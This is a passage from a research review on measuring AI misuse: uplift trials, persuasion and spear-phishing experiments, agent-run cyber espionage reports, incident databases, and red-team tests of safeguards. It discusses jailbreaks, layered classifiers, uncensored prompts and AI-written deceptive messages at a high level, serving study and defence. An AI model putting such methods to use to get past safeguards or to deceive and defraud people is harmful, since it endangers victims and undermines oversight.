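Of these explanations, the most directly supported is that models gave wrong answers that novices could not recognise, at least for cloning, where models helped least. But this evidence comes from chat records, not an experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone in every uplift study, which would be easy for the planning part of cloning. If the model still picks the wrong fragments when a specialist writes the question, better training for users would achieve little; otherwise,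 the novices' questions were the problem.

### Newer models, trained biologists and regular trials

Researchers disagree about adding new models during a trial. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version so that everyone knows what the trial measured, but Active Site let participants use new models as they came out, as a real user could. Its participants got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1, the last model added, on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The results describe the models of mid-2025. Later models might stop giving wrong DNA sequences, so the cloning result may become outdated sooner than the others.

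Neither laboratory trial recruited trained biologists, who account for most of today's risk from lone attackers according to Righetti's figures. The results therefore do not show how much models help them. A trial with experts would be harder to recruit for and to score, and it would need tighter oversight if their work came close to the real danger.

In the account published by METR, Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, proposes running large trials about every six months. Companies would keep benchmarking each new model, and the trials would show how far the benchmark scores could be trusted. A trial for every release would be impractical because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

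The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and argues that money is not the main obstacle. A team of four worked on the trial for over a year, and few people can organise such a study. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap. A trial with the 500 participants needed to detect a doubling should therefore cost less than $6.2 million, which is the cost per participant multiplied by 500.

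Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift between trials. Researchers would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores. These estimates would be unreliable for now, because there have been so few trials and because benchmark and laboratory results differed so widely in 2025. Regular trials would supply the missing data.

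Righetti's proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a trial shows that the model is more dangerous than its benchmarks suggested. The company can do this for a model on its own servers, provided that it developed the safeguards beforehand, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A trial of an open-weight model would therefore have to come before the release.

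## Experiments on persuasion, fraud and assisted hacking

The biology trials measured how much a model helps the person using it. Persuasion and fraud target someone else, so researchers can measure whether that person changes their mind, clicks a link or hands over money. A typical experiment randomly assigns people to receive messages from a model, messages from a human, or no persuasive message. Researchers use the human messages to test whether the model achieves anything a hired writer could not.

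### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. AISI funded the work and employs several of the authors. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

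The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a tournament among 1,154 crowd workers to find the 87 most persuasive. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

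| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the model would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The model was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

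The model did lose its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally sent almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. Under these limits, it tied with the coached debaters (95% interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the restriction. The restriction also changed length and speed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of claims, but that number predicted persuasiveness among the human groups too. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants hardly noticed which partners had told them more falsehoods, so a dishonest campaign would lose little by lying.

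Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, a median of ten months later. The model's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. A propagandist might therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote, or repeatedly. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Donations instead of opinions

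Participants give up nothing by moving a slider, and some may do it out of politeness. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a model's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers, or a model that discussed something neutral. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity.

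The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversations did, and the model raised 21.3 pence more. The model's effect was roughly three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the model and the canvassers is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

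People give away a pound they have just received more readily than their savings, and a canvasser might do better speaking on a doorstep than typing. Still, the donations show that the model can change what people do with money. The experiment is acceptable because giving to a real charity harms nobody, but a fraudster with a fake appeal would need the same ability. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The lack of a lasting effect would hardly matter to a fraudster who wants one payment, though it matters to a charity that depends on regular giving.

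The researchers published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest. The transcripts contain personal data, and because they record how much each person was persuaded, they could help someone train a more persuasive model.

### A phishing test on volunteers

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested spear phishing on 101 people recruited through flyers and university mailing lists. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for the control email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails by a model alone, and 56% for emails by a model with human help.

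The control was an atypical spam message. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the researchers toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. The experts wrote one email for everyone in their group, while the model tailored each email to its recipient, so the tie does not show that the model writes as well as an expert with the same information.

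With about 25 people per group, the 95% interval around 54% runs from 35% to 72%. The tailored emails clearly beat the spam, but the data are consistent with the model being about 28 percentage points better or worse than the experts.

A larger field experiment gave a different ranking. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails tailored by models, and 24.2% for emails tailored by hand.

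Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Heiding's volunteers were expecting emails and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, whereas Czybik's team started with only an email address. Czybik's team also used models that run on an attacker's own machines, and chose them partly for speed. The wording of the message also affects click rates. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of simulated phishing, describes a test on 7,225 undergraduates in which the average click rate was 13.3%, but 37.3% for a message threatening their course registration. A click rate from one experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another population, though comparisons within a randomized experiment can still be sound.

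Emails tailored by a model may be more dangerous than emails tailored by hand, even though they are less persuasive. On Czybik's figures, 242 model-tailored emails would produce about 24 clicks, the same as 100 tailored by hand. At 3 cents an email, personalising the 242 would cost about $7, and nobody would have to write them.

### Consent and deception

People who know a phishing email is coming will look for it, so when Heiding's volunteers agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", the researchers did not mention phishing or say that they would track clicks. A university ethics board reviewed the plan beforehand, including how much personal information the study would use, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

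The 180 participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew from the consent page that the messages were fictional and AI-generated. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relies on ratings, because testing such emails on the people they target raises substantial ethical concerns. Both studies measure how people judge a message when they are looking for faults in it, which may differ from how they would act on it while going through a full inbox.

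*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) used two experiments to study phishing. In the first, participants were told to examine emails one by one. People concentrate harder than usual under such instructions, while real phishing catches them off guard, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which the phishing email arrived unannounced. They asked for informed consent only afterwards.

Czybik and colleagues worked with the university's data protection office, security team and administration. They built the test into existing training so that they could observe people during ordinary work, but an institution's approval does not mean that each recipient has consented.

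### A week of trust-building

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the trust-building stage in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Participants thought they were chatting with two people for a study of online relationships, but one partner was a model. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

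Of the 22 people who finished, 46% (about ten) installed the app recommended by the model and 18% (four) installed the one recommended by the human. They also reported trusting the model more (P = 0.007). The difference in trust is the stronger result, because the P value for compliance could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many people installed both apps. The model and the human also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who are probably less skilled at manipulating people than experienced scammers.

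An ethics board allowed the deception because the experiment could not have worked without it and the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging. The researchers excluded people in severe distress and checked the chats twice a day. At the end, they told participants the truth and let them have their data deleted.

Installing a harmless app is very different from losing money. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that senior staff take over the conversation when it is time to extract money, because they consider that stage too important to automate. Similarly, someone who clicks a phishing link may then close the page, or a bank may stop the payment. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but their experiment recorded only clicks, so it doesn't show what happens afterwards.

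The average participant may also be the wrong person to study, because scammers drop people who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply and spend their time on the rest. An experiment on ordinary volunteers could underestimate how well a model would do with those targets. On the other hand, Gressel's participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while many real targets would stop replying.

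### Hacking with an AI assistant

The target of assisted hacking is a computer, so researchers again measure the user. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people at a 24-hour university competition with 17 new capture-the-flag challenges. Every participant could use a chat assistant that ran on Claude models.

The highest scorers generally knew both security and AI well. Among people with little security knowledge, 64% of those with more AI experience reached middling or high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge, as did two of the three people who knew security but had little AI experience.

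These comparisons may overstate the importance of skill with AI. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI, which partly measures practice at security challenges. Some individual scores may also include teammates' work. The study had no group without the assistant, so it cannot show how much the assistant helped anyone.

The chat records help explain why skill mattered. Experienced AI users succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, and inexperienced users at 27%. Players who knew security told the assistant what they had noticed and suspected, which steered it towards a workable approach. Weaker players often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution, then repeated the request when that failed. Repeating it worked only 13% of the time. One complete beginner, who instead asked the assistant for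 explanations and used them in the next attempt, came second among the players with no experience.

Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best one solved 12 of the 17 in about four hours, for roughly $95, and would have come second in the competition. The same model solved only three challenges in the weakest agent, so software design made a large difference. The best agent's developers later had it retry the five challenges it had failed, with occasional help from a human, and it solved two more, enough for first place. That would not be a fair win over the human teams, because the agent got a second try at the challenges it had failed.

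Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in biology, where models working alone often outscored the novices using them. If the user is what limits performance, a tool that needs less direction could help novices more than a better chat assistant would.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one novice who used an agent framework for security testing. She solved four of five exercises from an Austrian national competition. She finished two of the four faster than the average time reported by people who had tried them, and two more slowly, including one that took her seven hours against an average of under two. She was also a co-author of the paper and had about six years' experience as a systems engineer. Her case shows that someone with a related background can get this far with an agent, but not how far she would have got without one.

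A crossover design could answer that. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing security flaws, each participant works on two programs by hand and two with an AI assistant. The assignment varies, so some people repair each program with the assistant and others without it. Competition organisers could rotate access to an assistant in the same way, although players would have to do without it for half of the event.

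Success in a competition transfers only partly to real networks. Competition targets, like AISI's range The Last Ones, have a solution and nobody defending them. A criminal may spend days on a system that has no usable flaw, and one who gets in still has to turn access into money. But criminals can take longer than 24 hours and choose the weakest of many possible victims, whereas competitors have to attack what the organisers give them.

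### Frequent harms and rare ones

Common, minor harms are much easier to study than rare catastrophes. Researchers can use a harmless web page in place of a criminal's, get results within days, and repeat the test with each new model. About 210 people per group would be enough to distinguish a click rate of 3.9% from one of 10.0% with 80% power, according to the formula used earlier for the Active Site trial.

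Human-caused epidemics are too rare for researchers to measure a model's effect on them directly. Suppose a model doubled the annual chance of one from 0.3%, the median expert's estimate, to 0.6%. Detecting the change with the same statistical power would take about 6,200 years of observation with the model and another 6,200 without it. Researchers therefore have to estimate such a risk from its separate stages, whereas a single phishing experiment can test the whole path from message to click.

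Frequency is less helpful to researchers studying the worst cases of fraud. Gressel and colleagues report that victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If one phishing click in a thousand led to a loss of $100,000, the average loss would be $100 per click, but a few people would bear all of it. An experiment that sent model-tailored emails to 7,700 people and got Czybik's 10% click rate would produce 770 clicks. It would be more likely than not to include at least one such victim, but it would include far too few to measure how much a model had changed the risk, even if an ethics board allowed the losses.

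## Observed misuse of deployed systems

Records of real misuse can include criminals hiding from the police and victims losing their savings, which experiments can't. Developers, security firms, journalists, police forces and academics collect these records. Each group sees only part of the activity, and its counts depend on both how much misuse took place and how hard the group looked.

| Source | What its authors can see | What they usually miss |
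|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | Requests, answers and account details on their own service | Other companies' models, models that people run privately, and much of what happens to the victims |
| Security firms' investigations | Traces on victims' computers, malicious code, attackers' servers | Whether a model helped, and victims who never call them in |
| Incident databases | Events that journalists covered | Cases that nobody noticed or that victims kept quiet |
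| Court and police records | Suspects, victims and losses | Unreported crimes, and the use of AI where it makes no difference to the charge |
| Studies of criminal forums | What offenders ask for, sell and complain about | States, organised groups, and people who keep a good method to themselves |
| Scans of exposed servers | Which models strangers can reach over the internet | What anyone asks those models, and all models that are not exposed |

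A developer may not know who is using its service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers. In the company's logs, that activity appears to come from the keys' rightful owners. Offenders also work across several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they typically combine models with websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one model. Google can see more than most developers because it owns both the Gemini models and Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins.

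The publishers of these reports also have their own interests. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) warns that the security industry has clear incentives to present small experiments by criminals as a major phenomenon. Academics have instead interviewed police officers, but interviews show what defenders notice, which may differ from what offenders do. Courts examine evidence more strictly than any of these sources, but usually long after the crime and only in cases where the police have caught someone.

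### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity by a group it calls GTG-1002. It made the activity public two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the company had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which used the programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government.

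The most repeated claim, which AI Era's *GTG-1002* quotes from Anthropic, is that AI carried out 80–90% of "tactical operations" independently. SecureWorld reported this as 80–90% of the "intrusion lifecycle", which is a different quantity. The share of operations depends on how many small actions the agent takes. If a human makes ten decisions while an agent runs 90 scans, the agent performs 90% of the operations. If the agent runs 990 scans, its share rises to 99%, although the human still makes the same ten decisions.

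Hughes and colleagues point out that, by Anthropic's own account, the attackers used AI to run common open-source tools at greater scale, not to invent new methods. They also cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. The figure of 30 organisations refers to targets, not successful break-ins.

Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected organisations, government agencies and industry partners, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Those recipients may have been able to check what Anthropic told them against their own records. Other outsiders could not confirm who the attackers were or how much of the work AI did. To check the 80–90% figure for AI's share of the work, they would need the logs and an explanation of how Anthropic counted operations.

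### Threat reports in 2026

The full version of OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance and other scams and four covert influence operations. Four months earlier, the company had seen no evidence that its models were giving attackers novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025).

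In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use. Google also announced the first case it had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google says its own discovery may have prevented that.

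Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly 50 organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month.

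Outsiders can check more of this report than of the one on GTG-1002, because this one lists technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Microsoft had also described one of the Russian group's methods in a July report, which supports Anthropic's description of that method but not its account of what Claude did.

Anthropic's cases only partly support its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Small groups did work that, by the company's estimate, would have needed many skilled people a year earlier, but the people involved were not all beginners. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were studying at a university computing school, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. Anthropic also states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel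 it has found, so the share that relied on agents is not an estimate of how often misuse in general relies on them.

Findings from a larger sample depend less on a few striking cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. However, the sample contains only accounts that Anthropic had detected and banned, so it may under-represent the people best at avoiding detection.

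### What offenders say on forums

To study whether criminals gain from AI, Hughes and colleagues searched for AI-related words in CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They kept 97,895 threads begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Software sorted these by topic, and two researchers coded about 3,200 of them by hand. One of the two read over 20,000 more discussions.

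The researchers found that AI had caused little disruption. It mostly helped people who could already program, and mostly with ordinary programming. Novices got more use out of ready-made attack scripts than out of AI. Many people asked for free access to chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had succeeded with them. AI had made more difference in schemes that already relied on automation and brought low returns, such as mass-produced websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams.

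In a later sample, which runs to July 2026, using Claude for programming spread quickly from January, much as it did in legitimate companies. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. The researchers also saw more scams offering fake access to Claude. Anthropic, which sees the market from a different position, independently describes a group whose customers paid for cheap access to Claude and got a different model.

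The forum study did not compare offenders' success with and without AI, as a trial would. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people misjudge their own productivity and that successful users may stay silent. But they argue that real gains would have produced tutorials and paid services, as working methods normally do in these communities. This is a good argument about low-level cybercrime, but it does not extend to organised crime groups and states, which the study leaves out. The forum study and Anthropic's report can therefore both be right. The forum results also resemble those of the hacking competition, where players who knew both security and AI generally did best.

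The choice of cases can mislead, as the researchers found when they had a language model pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. Taken alone, these threads gave a "wholly misleading" picture because they were overwhelmingly about coding. The random and topic-based samples showed that other uses were far more common.

### A scan of exposed models

People who run an open-weight model on their own machine leave no record with the model's developer, but outsiders can detect some of these machines. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days searching the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for hosting models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but owners can change that setting. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries. About 36% appeared only once, while the most persistent 13%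 accounted for nearly 76% of sightings.

Such totals depend heavily on the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, a separate investigation, counted 10,600 exposed instances. Counting every host seen over nearly ten months will normally give a larger number than counting those online at one time, and may count a machine twice if its address changes.

The scan's best-known result comes from a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and they judged that 7.5% of those "could potentially enable harmful activity". SentinelOne's own report gives neither figure. It gives a narrower count, a lower bound of 201 hosts (about one in 870) with standard "uncensored" prompts that remove safety restrictions.

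The 7.5% covers only prompts that the researchers could read, and it amounts to about 1.9% of all the models observed. The overall share would be about 1.9% if every hidden prompt were harmless and about 77% if every one were harmful. The visible prompts narrow this range only if they resemble the hidden ones, which nobody has shown.

Even a complete set of system prompts would not show how often the models are used for harm, because a system prompt records how someone set up the model, not what people asked it. A model with an "uncensored" prompt may belong to a hobbyist or a safety researcher, or receive no requests. A stranger could also use a model with an ordinary prompt to write thousands of scam messages without its owner noticing. Measuring harmful use would require a sample of requests, which the researchers could not collect from outside. The scan would also miss any model that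 a criminal keeps off the public internet.

### Counting news reports

The scan also shows how a finding can change when it enters an incident database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents. Reuters reported that hackers "could" target these computers, but OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text, states that hackers are exploiting thousands of models for crimes including scams and child sexual abuse material. The monitor classed the event as an incident, meaning that harm had occurred, rather than as a hazard. One of the researchers told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal", but the published figures do not measure criminal use.

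Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe wider biases in databases built from news, which over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. For example, news outlets may report a cloned voice that fools a bank but probably will not report ten thousand slightly better scam emails.

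Coding many incidents by the same rules can at least make the entries comparable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyses 1,901 incidents from the OECD monitor and compares them with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. Claude models labelled each incident with a type of risk, a start date and the companies involved. They had to support every label with a quotation, but a label could still be wrong if the news report was wrong. The researchers checked the main AI coder against a human on 100 incidents. If the two had agreed on 90 of them, for example, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 83% to 94%, which would leave roughly 110 to 320 of the 1,901 labels in dispute.

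The share of incidents that count as misuse depends on the definition and on which systems the database covers. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from another collection, the AI Incident Database, and found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems. It calls misuse the most prevalent threat for generative AI, but its definition includes unintended use, such as employees using AI tools without their employer's approval, which may not involve any intent to harm.

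### What a doubling of reports can mean

Suppose a developer reports twice as many cases of misuse this year as last year. The number of reported cases is a product:

reported cases = users × share of users who misuse the model × share of misusers the developer detects and reports

In the invented figures below, the developer reported 100 cases last year. Each of the other rows gives a different explanation for a count of 200 this year.

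| | Users | Misusers per million users | Share detected and reported | Actual misusers | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| More misuse per user | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| More users | 200 million | 10 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Better detection | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Many more users, less misuse per user | 400 million | 5 | 10% | 2,000 | 200 |

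Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm separately from exposure, which is the opportunity for harm to occur, and compare the two trends. They call a trend escalating if both exposure and harm per exposure are rising, and mitigating if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. They leave a question unclassified if the evidence is too weak, for example if the experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

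If exposure is measured by the number of users, the last row of the table would count as mitigating, even though the number of misusers has doubled. Misuse per user can fall just because millions of honest people have signed up, which doesn't make victims any safer. The number of misusers and the damage they do are often more important than the rate per user.

Counting harm is also difficult, because one database entry can represent one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, self-harm, which can happen without a malicious user. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the researchers' estimate of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries were composite accounts covering many conversations.

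Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than absolute numbers, partly because a developer's reports would still show the trend correctly if it always detected the same fraction of cases. But developers' detection does not stay constant. According to The National CIO Review, Anthropic updated its detection systems and added new classifiers after GTG-1002, so a later rise in its reported cases could be partly a result of that work.

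A low count is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and points to their safeguards as the reason. That may well be right, but the same result could occur if those models had fewer users or if the people misusing them were harder to detect.

Changes in overall crime also do not show how much crime involves AI. Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before it, but many other things changed over the same period.

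### Data that outsiders would need

To tell the rows of the table apart, outsiders need developers to publish the number of users or requests, the number of confirmed cases by type of harm, how each case came to light, and when they changed their detection methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. Without the other information, this total does not show whether misuse is becoming more common.

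An independent review of randomly chosen accounts would measure misuse without relying on the developer's detection, but it would have to be very large. If ten accounts in every million are malicious, a random sample of 100,000 contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewers could instead oversample accounts that classifiers flag, add a smaller random sample of the rest, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. They would still have to read private conversations, so the review would need strict confidentiality rules.

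Researchers can also estimate the total number of malicious operations by matching cases across organisations. Suppose a developer has found 200 operations on its service, security firms have separately found 50, and ten appear on both lists. The developer has caught a fifth of the operations the firms found. If it has caught the same fraction of all operations, there were about 1,000. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. The estimate will be too low if the organisations tip each other off, because that increases the overlap, and too high if they tend to find different kinds of attacker, such as amateurs and spies.

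Some of these data are too sensitive to publish, since they could identify victims or teach attackers how to avoid detection. Cambridge does not publish its CrimeBB collection for general use, but academics can use it for suitable projects if their institution signs a licence agreement. A similar arrangement for developers' case files would let researchers check the count of operations in a campaign such as GTG-1002, or have a second team judge whether an account was malicious.

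The law does not yet require anything like this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act provides for serious incidents to be reported to several authorities, but gives nobody a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a handful of frontier developers and do not require public disclosure. They apply to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, so an ordinary romance scam would not have to be reported.

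## Tests of safeguards

Researchers also test safeguards directly, by playing the attacker and recording how far they get, because counts of detected misuse cannot show how well a safeguard works. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to UKTN (2025). The time this took ranged from minutes to hours, so the tests are more useful for showing how strong a defence is than whether it can fail at all.

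### Layers of protection

Developers use several safeguards together because each fails in different circumstances. The table combines the safeguards described in two 2025 publications. *Frontier Mitigations*, by the Frontier Model Forum, describes the practices of the forum's member companies. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes the safeguards of a hypothetical developer.

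| Layer | How it works | Failure it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Plain requests for dangerous help |
| Input classifier | A separate model screens each request | A harmful request that the main model would answer |
| Output classifier | A separate model screens the answer, often while the main model is writing it | A harmful answer to a request that looked harmless |
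| Monitoring across conversations | Software or staff search past activity for patterns | A harmful project spread over conversations that each look innocent |
| Account checks and restricted access | The company verifies users and keeps some abilities for approved ones | Banned users who return, and strangers who want the riskiest abilities |
| Enforcement | The company suspends or bans accounts and reports serious cases to the police | Users who would otherwise keep trying until something worked |

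Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge intact, so anyone who finds a wording that the model does not refuse may get its full help. The classifiers may still flag that wording. Some developers add a probe, a small classifier that needs very little compute and takes the main model's internal calculations as input. Human reviewers can judge unclear cases better than software, but they are slow and have to read private conversations.

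If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, together they let through only 1%, but they could let through as much as 10% if the same disguise fools both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined this overlap in Anthropic's classifiers. The scores from a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those from two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks.

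### What testers measure

The simplest measure is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, but it can make the model look safer than it is because attackers can try again. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that tests of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one per 29 attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

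Testers therefore also record effort. In the method that Clymer and colleagues propose, each tester works through a list of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent. Because account bans would interrupt this work, the developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account to their hours. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks. If a tester worked for ten hours, would have lost six accounts, and needed five hours to replace each one, the recorded effort is 40 hours. A safety case can then use these hours to estimate risk.

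A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and its breadth also matters. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, but researchers disagree about how many. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues looked for one that could get a model to answer all eight of their target questions. A jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight would meet FAR.AI's standard for breadth but not the one Cunningham and colleagues used.

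An answer may also be too poor to help anyone. In Anthropic's tests, language models graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards. Jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions that had four options each. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other, while guessing would give 25%. An attacker who got past the safeguards might therefore receive unreliable advice. But the drop in accuracy differed so much between the two jailbreaks that it may be small with others.

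How quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks determines how long each one stays useful. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its models every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find is worth much less if it works for one day than if it works for six months. After a fix, testers have to try variations on the old jailbreak, because the developer may have blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

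### Rare attackers and many false alarms

A company could stop all misuse by refusing every request, so a test of safeguards also has to count wrongful refusals. Even a very accurate classifier produces many of them when harmful conversations are rare.

Suppose 10 of 10 million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 9.5 harmful conversations on average and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one flagged conversation in 1,050 would be harmful. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need about 830 hours, or five months of one person's full-time work, to find the nine or ten harmful ones.

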